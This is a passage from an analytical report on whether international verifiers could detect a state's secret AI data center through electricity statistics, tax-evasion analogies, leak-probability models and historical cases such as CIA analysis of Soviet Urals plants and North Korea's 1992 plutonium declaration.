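| China, 10,368 TWh | 1% | 0.16 | 7% | 39 GW |
| China, 10,368 TWh | 0.1% | 1.6 | 50% | 3.9 GW |
| Average Chinese province, 334 TWh | 1% | 5.1 | Over 99% | 1.3 GW |
| Small country, 120 TWh | 5% | 2.8 | 89% | 2.3 GW |
| Small country, 120 TWh | 1% | 14 | Over 99% | 0.45 GW |

The last column follows from requiring h to be at least 3.29σ (twice 1.645). At a 1% error, China could hide almost 39 GW before the verifier had a 95% chance of detecting it. That would power about 30 million H100s, 1.5 times Epoch's count of the world's frontier AI chips. At the same error, the verifier would detect the 9 GW supercomputer projected for 2030 in the earlier table only 19% of the time.

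Waiting for more annual totals wouldn't help much. If each year's error were independent of the last, the accumulated load would grow in proportion to the number of years, and the accumulated error in proportion to the square root of that number. The ratio of load to error would reach 3.29 after about 400 years. Real errors tend to repeat because statisticians keep using the same methods, and when errors repeat, the ratio doesn't improve.

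### What provincial figures add

A data center accounts for a much larger share of its province's electricity use than of the country's. Mainland China's 31 provinces and equivalent regions use an average of 334 TWh each. If the whole Plan A load were in an average province and the standard error were again 1%, the load would be 5.1 times the standard error.

The verifier would have to correct for running 31 tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate in each, it would have an 80% chance of at least one false alarm in a country with no hidden load. Raising the threshold from 1.645 to 2.94 standard errors lowers that chance to 5%, provided that the provinces' errors are independent. At the higher threshold, the verifier would still flag the province with the hidden load 98% of the time.

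The state could respond by spreading its chips evenly across all 31 provinces. The hidden load in each province would then be 0.55 TWh, the same 0.16 standard errors as before. Provincial balances also depend on reported electricity flows between provinces, which cancel out in the national total. The state's grid companies hold those figures too, so they could falsely report that the hidden electricity had gone to a neighboring province.

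A verifier can remove much of the error that provincial records share by comparing each province with the others. If 31 equal provinces had independent errors of 1%, these would partly cancel and the national total would be accurate to about 0.18%. An error of 1% in the national total must therefore come mostly from something the provinces share, such as a standard assumption about grid losses that is slightly wrong everywhere.

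### Smaller categories of user

Dividing consumption by type of user also gives the verifier a smaller total to examine. *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that internet data services used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier. That was about 1% of China's total of 5,090 TWh, which Chu (2026) reports in *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity*. The category may not include every data center, since companies and ministries may run their own and record the electricity under other headings.

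Suppose the state reported the hidden data center's electricity under this heading but left the chips out of its declaration. Six months of Plan A's load would be 8.5 TWh, or 17% of the category. If the verifier could use the declared chips to estimate how much electricity data centers should use, with a standard error of 10%, it would have about a 50% chance of flagging the excess, compared with 7% using the national total.

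The state could avoid this by choosing a different category. Electric vehicle charging and battery swapping used 81 TWh in the same six months, a rise of 56.9%. If 8.5 TWh of that belonged to a secret data center, the true rise would have been about 40%, which is also remarkable but believable. A load is easier to hide in a fast-growing category because nobody can reliably predict how much electricity the category should use. The verifier would need separate evidence about vehicles and their mileage to detect the false entry.

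### Comparing one year with the next

Year-on-year comparisons can remove errors that stay the same. Let r be the difference between the verifier's estimate and the official figure in a given year. It consists of a constant bias b, the hidden load h, and a random error e:

r₁ = b + h₁ + e₁

r₂ = b + h₂ + e₂

Subtracting the first year from the second gives

r₂ − r₁ = (h₂ − h₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

The bias cancels out, however large it is, but the random errors from the two years combine to give a standard error √2 times that of a single year.

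This helps more when more of the error is constant. If the 1% error in China's total were almost all constant bias, with a random part of 0.1%, the standard error of the difference would be about 15 TWh. The verifier would then have a 32% chance of flagging Plan A's load in the year it started up. Comparing four-year averages from before and after startup would raise the chance to 75%, but the project would have been running for four years by then.

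Comparing years cancels a constant hidden load along with the bias, so it can't reveal a data center that was already running at full power in the first year of good data. A state could also keep each annual increase small by bringing its chips into use over several years. The verifier would do best with reliable records from before the state had a reason to cheat.

The bias may not be constant either. If official figures always miss 1% of consumption, the missing amount grows as consumption grows. Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026) quotes an energy official who expects consumption to rise by about 600 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030. One percent of that is 6 TWh, so the discrepancy would grow each year by about a third of Plan A's load even if nobody hid anything.

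A verifier without an outside estimate of supply could compare reported growth with a forecast, but errors in the forecast could hide Plan A's load, which would be less than 3% of the expected annual increase. An error of one percentage point in a forecast of China's growth rate is about 104 TWh, as large as the error the verifier was trying to remove.

### Monthly and hourly figures

Monthly data show more precisely when a load started, but they also vary more with weather and business conditions. People's Daily reported in *China's power use surge spotlights industrial upgrading, emerging-sector momentum* (2026) that China used 1,033 TWh in August 2026, 1.7% more than in August 2025. This comparatively slow growth added about 17 TWh in one month, as much as Plan A's load would use in a year. The hidden chips would have used 1.5 TWh that month.

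National hourly figures vary even more in absolute terms. Chu reports that the country's peak load rose from 1,518 GW on a Friday in July 2026 to 1,551 GW the following Tuesday. That 33 GW increase is 17 times the Plan A load. Since AI chips can run all night, the verifier would do better to look at the quietest hours, when other users draw less. But if the overnight minimum were half the peak, the hidden load's share of national load would rise only from 0.13% to 0.25%.

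Hourly records are more useful for a small part of the grid. A sudden increase of 1.95 GW would be hard to miss in a province that draws 40 GW, as long as the verifier could see the real meter readings. An operator could avoid such a jump by switching on its servers a few at a time over several months. The verifier would then have to look for a gradual rise in minimum overnight demand, which new factories and warmer nights can also cause.

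### A comparison with nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of test. At a plant that processes uranium or plutonium, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

This should be zero apart from measurement error, like the residual in an energy balance. Inspectors compare it with its standard error to decide whether someone might have removed material.

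Nuclear inspectors at a large plant face the same difficulty as a verifier checking China's electricity total. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year might measure it with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. That is a tenth of the standard error, so a yearly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag its removal about 6% of the time. For the test to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, about 263 kilograms would have to be missing, enough for some 33 bombs.

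Inspectors can improve on this by closing the balance more often. The plant handles about 154 kilograms in a week, so a standard error of 1% is 1.5 kilograms. Stealing all 8 kilograms in one week would cause a discrepancy of more than five standard errors, ignoring errors in measuring the stock inside the plant. But stealing 150 grams every week would again cause a weekly discrepancy of only a tenth of a standard error. A data center resembles the second case because it uses electricity continuously. Shorter accounting periods therefore help mainly with finding when it started, and smaller areas help with finding where it is.

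Nuclear inspectors also have advantages that an energy verifier lacks. They can weigh and sample the plutonium themselves, seal containers and install cameras, and the operator can stop the plant to take inventory. No government would shut down its power stations to let foreign inspectors measure its coal stocks. Even with these advantages, nuclear agencies don't rely on accounting alone.

### What cryptocurrency mining shows

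Cryptocurrency miners run large numbers of specialized computers day and night, so their electricity use resembles an AI data center's. Their quick moves between countries provide a rough natural experiment for the two worked cases.

China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and many miners took their machines to Kazakhstan. Electricity demand there rose sharply, the country ran short of power, and the grid operator cut miners off. These effects are to be expected on a small grid. If annual consumption is 120 TWh, 1 GW of mining running all year adds more than 7%. But the Kazakh authorities weren't trying to hide the increase. A government trying to hide it could have built new generating capacity first to avoid the shortages, and a verifier would then have had to find the extra demand in falsified records.

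Some miners stayed in China and kept mining illegally. One gigawatt of mining would be less than 0.1% of China's electricity consumption, far too little to identify in a national total. Researchers instead inferred the miners' presence from the internet addresses of machines that connected to mining pools, which are services that combine miners' computing power. This evidence is also imperfect, because miners can disguise those addresses. A secret AI project wouldn't need to connect to an outside pool.

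The miners who stayed were hiding from their own government, which could read every meter in the country and search any building. They still managed to keep operating for a time, which suggests that even detailed records don't quickly reveal every large user. Detection should be harder when the government is hiding the load and foreigners are searching for it.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW, and estimated their combined capacity at 10,275 MW. At full power, these sites would use about 90 TWh a year, more than five times Plan A's load and a little over 2% of American electricity consumption. If the national consumption figure had a standard error of 1%, even that much use would be only a little over two standard errors.

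### Where other methods can detect smaller sites

Koopmanschap and Barten consider each detection method in turn and conclude that data centers are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, detection becomes much harder. If a state conceals its sites, they can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

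The lower figure comes mainly from satellite images. A data center of 10,000 H100-equivalents may cover only 2,000 square meters, but it has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, which usually requires an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a large cooling array on a small building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

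Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis, in which an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a state may be able to hide larger ones by disguising its cooling equipment or putting it underground.

Even so, the satellite limit of 10 MW is almost 4,000 times smaller than the 39 GW a hidden load would have to reach to be detectable in China's national total. For a site of 100,000 H100s, the national test would flag the missing electricity 5.1% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an honest state. On the 120 TWh grid, it would flag a site of that size 24% of the time, so the records would provide some evidence but would still miss most such sites.

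A 10 MW load does show up in an individual customer's bills, because a utility can easily measure it at a single connection. The verifier must then work out what the customer uses the power for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it lacks many Chinese and company-owned sites. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also draw that much power around the clock. A list of all customers this large would be short enough for inspectors to check, but the state would have to provide an accurate one.

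A state could divide Plan A's 1.5 million H100-equivalents among 15 sites of 100,000 or 150 sites of 10,000. Either way, its total electricity use and the national residual would be the same, but the state would have to keep every site secret. If each of the 15 larger sites had an independent 80% chance of escaping detection, the chance that all 15 would escape would be only about 3.5%.

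## Does a lie cost more when more records and people are involved?

In a country as large as China, a state could hide a very large data center even from a verifier with good outside data. Cross-checking might still deter the state if keeping the false records consistent were burdensome enough.

A government that compared the value of the project with the three costs of the lie would go ahead if

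V > A + H + P × S

where V is what the secret data center is worth to the government, A is the cost of altering the records, H is the harm to its planning, P is the chance of exposure, and S is what exposure would cost it.

### The work of altering records

Paying officials to maintain false records would cost little for any state that can afford the data center. At 2025 prices, the chips in Plan A's median estimate would cost about $47 billion. If the state paid 300 officials $50,000 a year each to maintain false tables, that would cost $15 million a year, or 0.03% of what it spent on chips. Ten times as many officials would bring this to 0.3%.

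The economics paper *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies agreements in which one side can lie at a cost. It considers two people, one with a certain income and one with an uncertain income, such as a farmer who depends on the harvest. The farmer dislikes risk, so both can gain from a contract in which the farmer pays more in good years. But the farmer can falsify the size of the harvest at some cost. If hiding a dollar's worth of grain costs 30 cents, the farmer will do it to reduce the payment by 40 cents, but not by 20.

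A contract that removes the motive to lie therefore can't make the payment depend too heavily on the reported harvest. Lacker and Weinberg found that, for a broad class of falsification costs, the best such contract has a fixed payment for poor harvests. Above a certain point, the payment rises with the harvest, but by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of harvest.

An agreement that bans large AI projects can't weaken the motive in this way. A state that admits to a forbidden data center loses the whole project, so to deter a lie, the cost of lying would have to approach the project's full value. In official statistics, a big lie also costs hardly more than a small one, unless the state has to change something physical, such as a coal stockpile that inspectors can measure, or pay an outsider to cooperate.

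### Why large firms find it hard to hide wages

The risk that someone reveals the lie could matter much more than the clerical work. Tax researchers have studied this risk because governments rely heavily on third parties, mostly employers, banks and pension funds, to report taxpayers' income. An employer and an employee could defeat this system by agreeing to report a lower wage and sharing the tax they save.

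Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, built a model of why such agreements break down in large firms. If the two sides could collude without any difficulty, third-party reporting would be useless. But in their model, a large firm needs accurate records to carry out complicated work, and any of the many employees who use those records can reveal the true figures to the government, deliberately or by accident.

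Suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of exposing the firm in a given year. A firm with 5 employees then has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of avoiding exposure that year, while a firm with 500 has less than a 1% chance.

The risk of exposure for a state with a hidden data center depends on how many people can tell that its published figures are false. Five hundred employees who never see the accurate records have nothing to reveal. Changing more tables need not increase the number of people who can tell, since one official with a spreadsheet could change them all.

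### Evidence from Danish and Chilean taxpayers

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured tax evasion in a representative sample of Danish taxpayers. The sample contained 42,784 people, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*. The experimenters randomly chose half of them for thorough audits and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

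The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The researchers concluded that advanced economies have little tax evasion mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, and less because people are reluctant to cheat.

The experiment randomized the audits but not the kinds of income people earned, so part of the gap could reflect differences between, say, shopkeepers and office workers. Auditors would also tend to miss wages that an employer and an employee both kept off the books. The near-zero figure is therefore weakest as evidence about this kind of evasion, which is the kind most similar to a state falsifying its records consistently.

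Value added tax (VAT) gives a seller a reason to hide a sale and a business buyer a reason to record it. At Chile's rate of 19%, a sawmill that sells wood for $100 owes $19. A furniture maker that turns the wood into tables and sells them for $150 owes $28.50, minus the $19 already charged on the wood. The sawmill would save $19 by leaving out the sale, but the furniture maker needs the invoice to claim its deduction. Someone who buys a table for their home gets no deduction, so they have no tax reason to ask for a receipt.

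*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested whether this paper trail deters evasion, using two randomized experiments among more than 400,000 Chilean firms. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such experiments, dates them to 2008 in its summary, *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement*. Announcing extra monitoring had less effect on transactions with a paper trail than on those without one, which Pomeranz takes as evidence that the trail was already deterring evasion. Enforcement also had strong effects on the suppliers of the firms under scrutiny. A firm that expects an audit would want proper invoices for its purchases.

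Coal sales leave a similar paper trail. A mining company wants to be paid for every tonne it delivers, and a foreign government that taxes coal exports wants a full record of them. Neither has a reason of its own to falsify its records to match an importing state's false figures. The paper trail is weakest where millions of homes and offices use the electricity, just as VAT enforcement is weakest when a shop sells to a household.

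### Offsetting a correction in Ecuador

Outside records are less useful if the person they contradict can adjust another figure. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied Ecuadorian firms whose reported revenue disagreed with third-party information. The tax authority notified the firms of the discrepancies, and most didn't respond. Those that did raised their reported revenue, and they matched the third-party figure when the notice stated it.

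But the firms also raised their reported costs. In the 2014 version of the paper, Carrillo and colleagues put the increase at 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, so the government collected little more tax. Suppose a firm had reported revenue of $100,000 and costs of $90,000, and third parties showed that its revenue was really $150,000. If it behaved like the average firm that responded, it would correct its revenue and raise its reported costs to $138,000. Its taxable profit would rise from $10,000 to only $12,000, although its true profit was $60,000 if the original cost figure was accurate.

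A state could respond to a verifier in the same way. Suppose the verifier shows it export data for 2.8 million tonnes of coal missing from its import figures. The state could correct the imports and add 2.8 million tonnes to its reported coal stocks, without changing its false electricity figures. This is easier if the verifier states the exact size of the discrepancy. The state could also ignore the query, as most of the Ecuadorian firms did.

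In a policy brief on the study, Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to help low-income countries raise much more tax. They expect it to become more useful as it covers more transactions and as governments get better at checking the figures it doesn't cover. For an energy verifier, a second record held by an outside party is therefore most useful if it covers the figure the state would otherwise adjust to offset the correction, such as coal stocks.

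### The chance that someone talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as that the United States faked the moon landings. Let N be the number of people who know the secret and p the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one leak is

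φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks a year and assumes that leaks occur at random times. The chance that the secret gets out within t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

He estimated p from three secrets that got out, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The three were PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which American public health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests.

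| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

Applying the lowest and highest estimates to groups of 100 and 10,000 people gives these chances of exposure within ten years:

| People who know | Lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
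| 10,000 | 33% | Over 99.9% |

The choice of p matters about as much as the size of the group. Grimes used the lowest value in his own tests so as to favor the conspirators. At that value, he calculated that a group of up to 1,257 people would have less than a 5% chance of exposure over ten years.

The original paper's formula fails when the size of the group changes over time, as a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces tφ with the sum of φ over the whole period. The results for groups of constant size, including those in the table, don't change.

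The corrected version is useful here because officials who retire still know the secret. Suppose 10,000 people work on a project and a tenth of them leave and are replaced each year. After ten years, 20,000 people know about it. At the lowest p, counting those who left raises the chance of exposure over the ten years from 33% to 45%.

Even with the correction, the formula can't give a chance of exposure above 63% in the first year, no matter how many people know, because φ can't exceed 1. This limit makes almost no difference for small groups or small values of p.

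### Problems with the formula

All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) argues that this sample may be biased, since nobody can count the secrets that were kept. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) adds that successful conspirators may punish leaks more harshly or choose their members more carefully. Both objections suggest that p could be lower for a well-run state secret.

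The head counts introduce an error in the opposite direction. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 for PRISM, knowing that far fewer people were probably aware of the program. If only 300 people were aware of it, p would be 100 times higher, and a group of 100 people would have a 33% chance of exposure over ten years instead of 0.4%.

It is also unclear whom to count. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who observed that the people who exposed the three secrets had discovered other people's wrongdoing and were not conspirators themselves. For a hidden data center, the count would then include any railway clerk or power engineer who could notice a discrepancy.

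Ross also rejects the assumption that people leak independently. Someone who has kept quiet for ten years will probably keep quiet for an eleventh, and senior members of a hierarchy can threaten junior ones. He sees no feasible way to estimate p. He calculates that for a group of 100 people, the formula with the lowest p gives only a 4% chance of exposure over a century.

A leak doesn't always expose a secret, because the public may not believe it. Exposure can also come too late to matter. Hagen cites another philosopher, David Coady, who points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A government that wants to train one powerful AI system may need to hide its data center for a year or two, and might not care much if the truth came out in the tenth year.

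So the percentages in the table are poor forecasts. The formula is more useful for comparing groups, because for small risks the chance of a leak is roughly proportional to the number of people multiplied by the number of years. It can therefore help judge how much extra risk the false statistics would add to a project that already has many participants.

Suppose 5,000 people build and run the data center and know that it is secret. At the lowest p, the chance of exposure over ten years is 18%. If the state then tells 300 officials so that they can falsify the energy records, the chance rises to 19%. If everyone is equally likely to leak, 300 extra people raise the chance by at most about two percentage points, whatever p is.

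The statisticians might be more likely to leak than the engineers, since they normally work in open offices and deal with foreign agencies. If each were ten times as likely to leak, the chance of a leak would rise to about 28%. The state could limit this risk by having a few officials alter the totals after everyone else had finished. Most of the statisticians would then be unaware of the lie, like the employees who never see the accounts.

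Even a small added risk of exposure could cost a government more than paying the officials involved. If it would pay $100 billion to avoid exposure, each added percentage point of risk costs it the equivalent of $1 billion. Ten years of salaries for 300 officials would come to $150 million.

### Planning with false figures

Grid controllers have to match generation to demand from moment to moment, which they can't do with false readings. Power stations need to know how much coal to order. So if the state understates its total electricity use, somebody must keep accurate figures for running the system while others prepare a lower set for publication.

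The state could give its long-term planners only the published figures, but the harm would depend on the country's size. In China, leaving out Plan A's median load would cause a far smaller error than the planners already make in forecasting the weather. On a 120 TWh grid, leaving out the same load could cause blackouts, so the planners would have to know the true load, and many of them would notice that the published totals were wrong.

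H and P are therefore highest on small grids, where a verifier with good outside data would almost certainly notice the missing electricity anyway. On China's grid, where the verifier most needs help, the planning burden nearly disappears.

The burden of lying also nearly disappears if the state tells the truth about total generation and lies only about who used the electricity. Grid controllers work with the real load and believe it comes from a smelter or an army base. They need no second set of figures, and planners build enough power stations because the total is accurate.

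Soviet planners often didn't know the truth because factory managers sent them false reports, but leaders who order a lie for foreign readers can keep the correct figures for themselves.

Keeping a true set of books does carry a risk, because an official could defect with it. Ross notes that a confession without documents may convince nobody. But if the official brings the real fuel and generation accounts, the verifier can compare them with the published tables line by line. The more thoroughly the state has falsified those tables, the more differences the verifier can find. A state that has only relabeled a customer has fewer incriminating documents that a defector could take.

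### When one government employs the record-keepers

A state can largely avoid the conditions that taxpayers face in Denmark and Chile. There, employers and employees, or buyers and sellers, have separate interests, and the tax authority can audit them and take them to court. In a country with a state-owned utility, the people who keep the electricity, customs and emissions records all work for the same government, which can order them to make their records agree. This is close to the frictionless collusion that makes third-party reporting useless in the model of Kleven and colleagues.

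An employee who exposes a firm's tax fraud reports it to a government that can offer protection, whereas an official who exposes a state's fraud has to report it to foreigners. The state may treat this as treason, and the official might need to get their family out of the country first. Fear of punishment should lower p, although it could also give officials a reason to defect.

Such orders would be much harder to give in a state with independent courts, a free press and private power companies, where many record-keepers could refuse. Even in an authoritarian state, a provincial governor or a mine manager may have private reasons to keep accurate accounts, but they would risk more by contradicting the national government than a Chilean furniture maker does by asking for an invoice.

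The clerical work still costs too little to deter a government that is buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The harm to planning is serious only on small grids. The risk of a leak exists everywhere, but most of it comes from the data center itself and would exist even if nobody compared records.

A lie can be harder to maintain when foreigners hold some of the records, because the government can't order them to cooperate. To falsify an exporting country's customs data, it would have to persuade that country's government to help. That government could demand money or favors, and could threaten to reveal the secret later. If the hidden coal came from five countries, the state would need all five to cooperate, so the lie would get harder as the number of records grew. But the state chooses its suppliers, so it could buy all the extra coal from one friendly government or dig it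 from its own mines.

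## When have cross-checks exposed something a state concealed?

Foreign governments and scientists have sometimes caught a state's false or incomplete account by comparing it with evidence the state didn't control. In an early example from the late 1950s, American analysts estimated the power supply of a secret Soviet plant that used about as much electricity as a 1 GW data center.

### Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals, 1958–59

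The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted to know how much nuclear weapons material the Soviet Union was producing. A plant's output was proportional to the electricity it used, so analysts tried to work out how much electricity reached three closed sites in the Urals. Kyshtym produced plutonium, and Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium, raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The CIA had not yet identified the purpose of the third site, near Nizhnyaya Tura. The Soviet government censored everything published about electricity in the region and left its nuclear cities off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

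Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes two methods the agency tried. Its economists estimated how much electricity the region generated, subtracted what ordinary users needed, and attributed the rest to the nuclear sites. Charles Reeves, who had once controlled power flows for the Boston Edison Company, traced the power stations and transmission lines that served each site. Managers doubted that either method would produce a reliable figure.

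In August 1958, Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the Urals grid's control room in Sverdlovsk. A large diagram on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. Someone had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges. Reeves didn't know what the symbols meant or how much of the region the diagram covered.

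Reeves started with one unusually long panel. Its connections matched a drawing of the Kama hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal, and that station had 24 small generators, which would need a long panel. Soviet publications had also reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a substation called South, near Sverdlovsk. Reeves followed these lines across the photograph to identify the South substation, then followed another line from there to the South Urals power station.

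Reeves could then test his reading of the symbols against two stations that a British delegation had visited in 1957. The panel for the South Urals station had eight dots, and the station had eight generators. The panel for the Mid-Urals station had five dots, and that station had five generators. The dots therefore probably stood for generators, so Reeves could count the generators at stations no foreigner had visited.

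Reeves needed another three months to understand the details of the picture and two more to work out what they implied. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs. A plan for expanding the region's power supply, published in a journal in 1948, proved a good guide to what the Soviets had built.

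A discrepancy in the number of power lines led Reeves directly to the uranium plant. The Soviet press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines running from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one line reaching the South substation from the north. A book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura, and it ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. Photographs from an American reconnaissance balloon then showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed to supply the uranium plant and the unidentified complex.

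In April 1959, Reeves estimated that Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, over ten transmission lines. He estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30%, for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym, and up to 100 MW for the third complex, near Nizhnyaya Tura, where the Soviets made and stored nuclear weapons. Three months later, an American U-2 spy plane photographed two of the sites. The images indicated that his estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk was about 10% too high, so the true figure was probably near 910 MW. They also showed that he was right about the substations near Nizhnyaya Tura. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so his estimate for the reactor went unchecked. The U-2 check was also an estimate, based on photographs, because the CIA could not read the plant's meters.

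Reeves was looking for a load that took up a very large share of a regional grid. A 1961 CIA report put the generating capacity available in the Urals at about 6,500 MW. Verkh Neyvinsk would have taken roughly 15% of that, and probably more in 1958, when the grid was smaller. If the economists had known the region's total load with a standard error of 5%, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged a load of this size more than 90% of the time.

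The CIA also knew or suspected where the nuclear sites were before Reeves began, so he was measuring hidden loads rather than searching for them. The Soviet authorities mostly withheld information rather than falsifying it. The anniversary book, for example, gave the line's real length, 102 miles. If the editors had changed that figure to match the distance to Sverdlovsk, Reeves would have lost his best clue, although the balloon photographs could still have helped him trace the route.

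It took about eight months to get from the photograph to an estimate, but the first power line to Verkh Neyvinsk had been in service since 1951. The CIA didn't confront the Soviet government with the estimate. It used the method and the economists' figures for another year to reconstruct the power supply of the Urals nuclear sites from 1947 to 1957.

### North Korea's plutonium declaration, 1992

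Inspectors exposed North Korea's false account much faster, because they could take samples. In May 1992, under a new agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), North Korea declared all its nuclear material. It said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single run, or campaign, at its Radiochemical Laboratory in 1990. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, puts the declared amount at about 100 grams, too little for a bomb. North Korean officials said the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods.

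The inspectors collected some of the separated plutonium, several kinds of radioactive waste, and dust from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria and affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States analyzed the samples. By July, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the results already conflicted with the declaration.

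The dust revealed when the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium has almost none, and it then builds up at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, then t years after separation

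R = e^(λt) − 1

where λ is the decay rate, ln 2 ÷ 14.3, or about 0.048 per year. The americium also decays, but with a half-life of more than 400 years this hardly matters over such a short time. Solving for the age gives

t = ln(1 + R) ÷ λ

Plutonium separated one year before the measurement has an R of about 5%, which rises to about 10% after two years and about 16% after three. Plutonium separated in a single campaign in 1990 should therefore all have given about the same age. Albright reports that the samples instead pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

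The method can fail if a sample contains material from several campaigns. An equal mixture of plutonium one and three years old would have an R of about 10%, which looks like a single two-year-old batch. The method also overestimates the age if the chemists didn't remove all the americium. The inspectors therefore needed samples from different places, and they had other measurements that didn't depend on the americium.

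One of these was the share of plutonium-240, which rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor. If the declared plutonium and the waste had come from the same rods, their shares would have matched. They differed, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods as well. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

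North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. It also said the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove box measurements. North Korea supplied few operating records to support its account.

The samples couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. If the extra material came from a small research reactor, it was at most a few tens of grams, but if it came from the main reactor at Yongbyon, it could have been several kilograms. Albright, who also drew on intelligence, estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, 60 to 130 times what it had declared.

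Older American satellite photographs showed a two-story building near the laboratory, with trenches between them that could have held pipes. In later photographs, earth covered the lower story. Inspectors had seen only one floor when they visited the building in September 1992. When the IAEA asked to examine the space underneath, North Korea refused, saying that the site was military and that the request relied on information from another country.

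On 1 April 1993, 11 months after North Korea's declaration, the IAEA's governing board found that the country was not complying with its agreement. The formal basis for the finding was North Korea's refusal to give inspectors access and information, which they had requested because of the isotope measurements. North Korea had already announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal in June.

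In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded the Yongbyon reactor so quickly that inspectors couldn't choose fuel rods from known positions in the core. Those rods might have shown whether earlier fuel was missing. After talks with former US President Jimmy Carter, North Korea agreed to freeze the program, but Albright found that September that inspectors were no closer to knowing how much plutonium it had produced in the past. The cross-check had exposed a false declaration within two months of the first inspections, but more than two years later nobody outside North Korea knew the true amount of plutonium.

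### South Africa's enriched uranium, 1991–93

In South Africa, inspectors relied much more on the state's own records. The government signed an agreement with the IAEA in September 1991 and the following month declared its nuclear material, including hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. Other countries suspected that it had built nuclear weapons and wanted to know whether it was withholding some of the uranium. The IAEA appointed a team to check whether the declaration was complete.

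Most of the highly enriched uranium came from a pilot plant that South Africa had already shut down. The team calculated a balance for the plant's uranium-235, which enrichment moves from one batch of uranium to another without creating or destroying it:

Uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium

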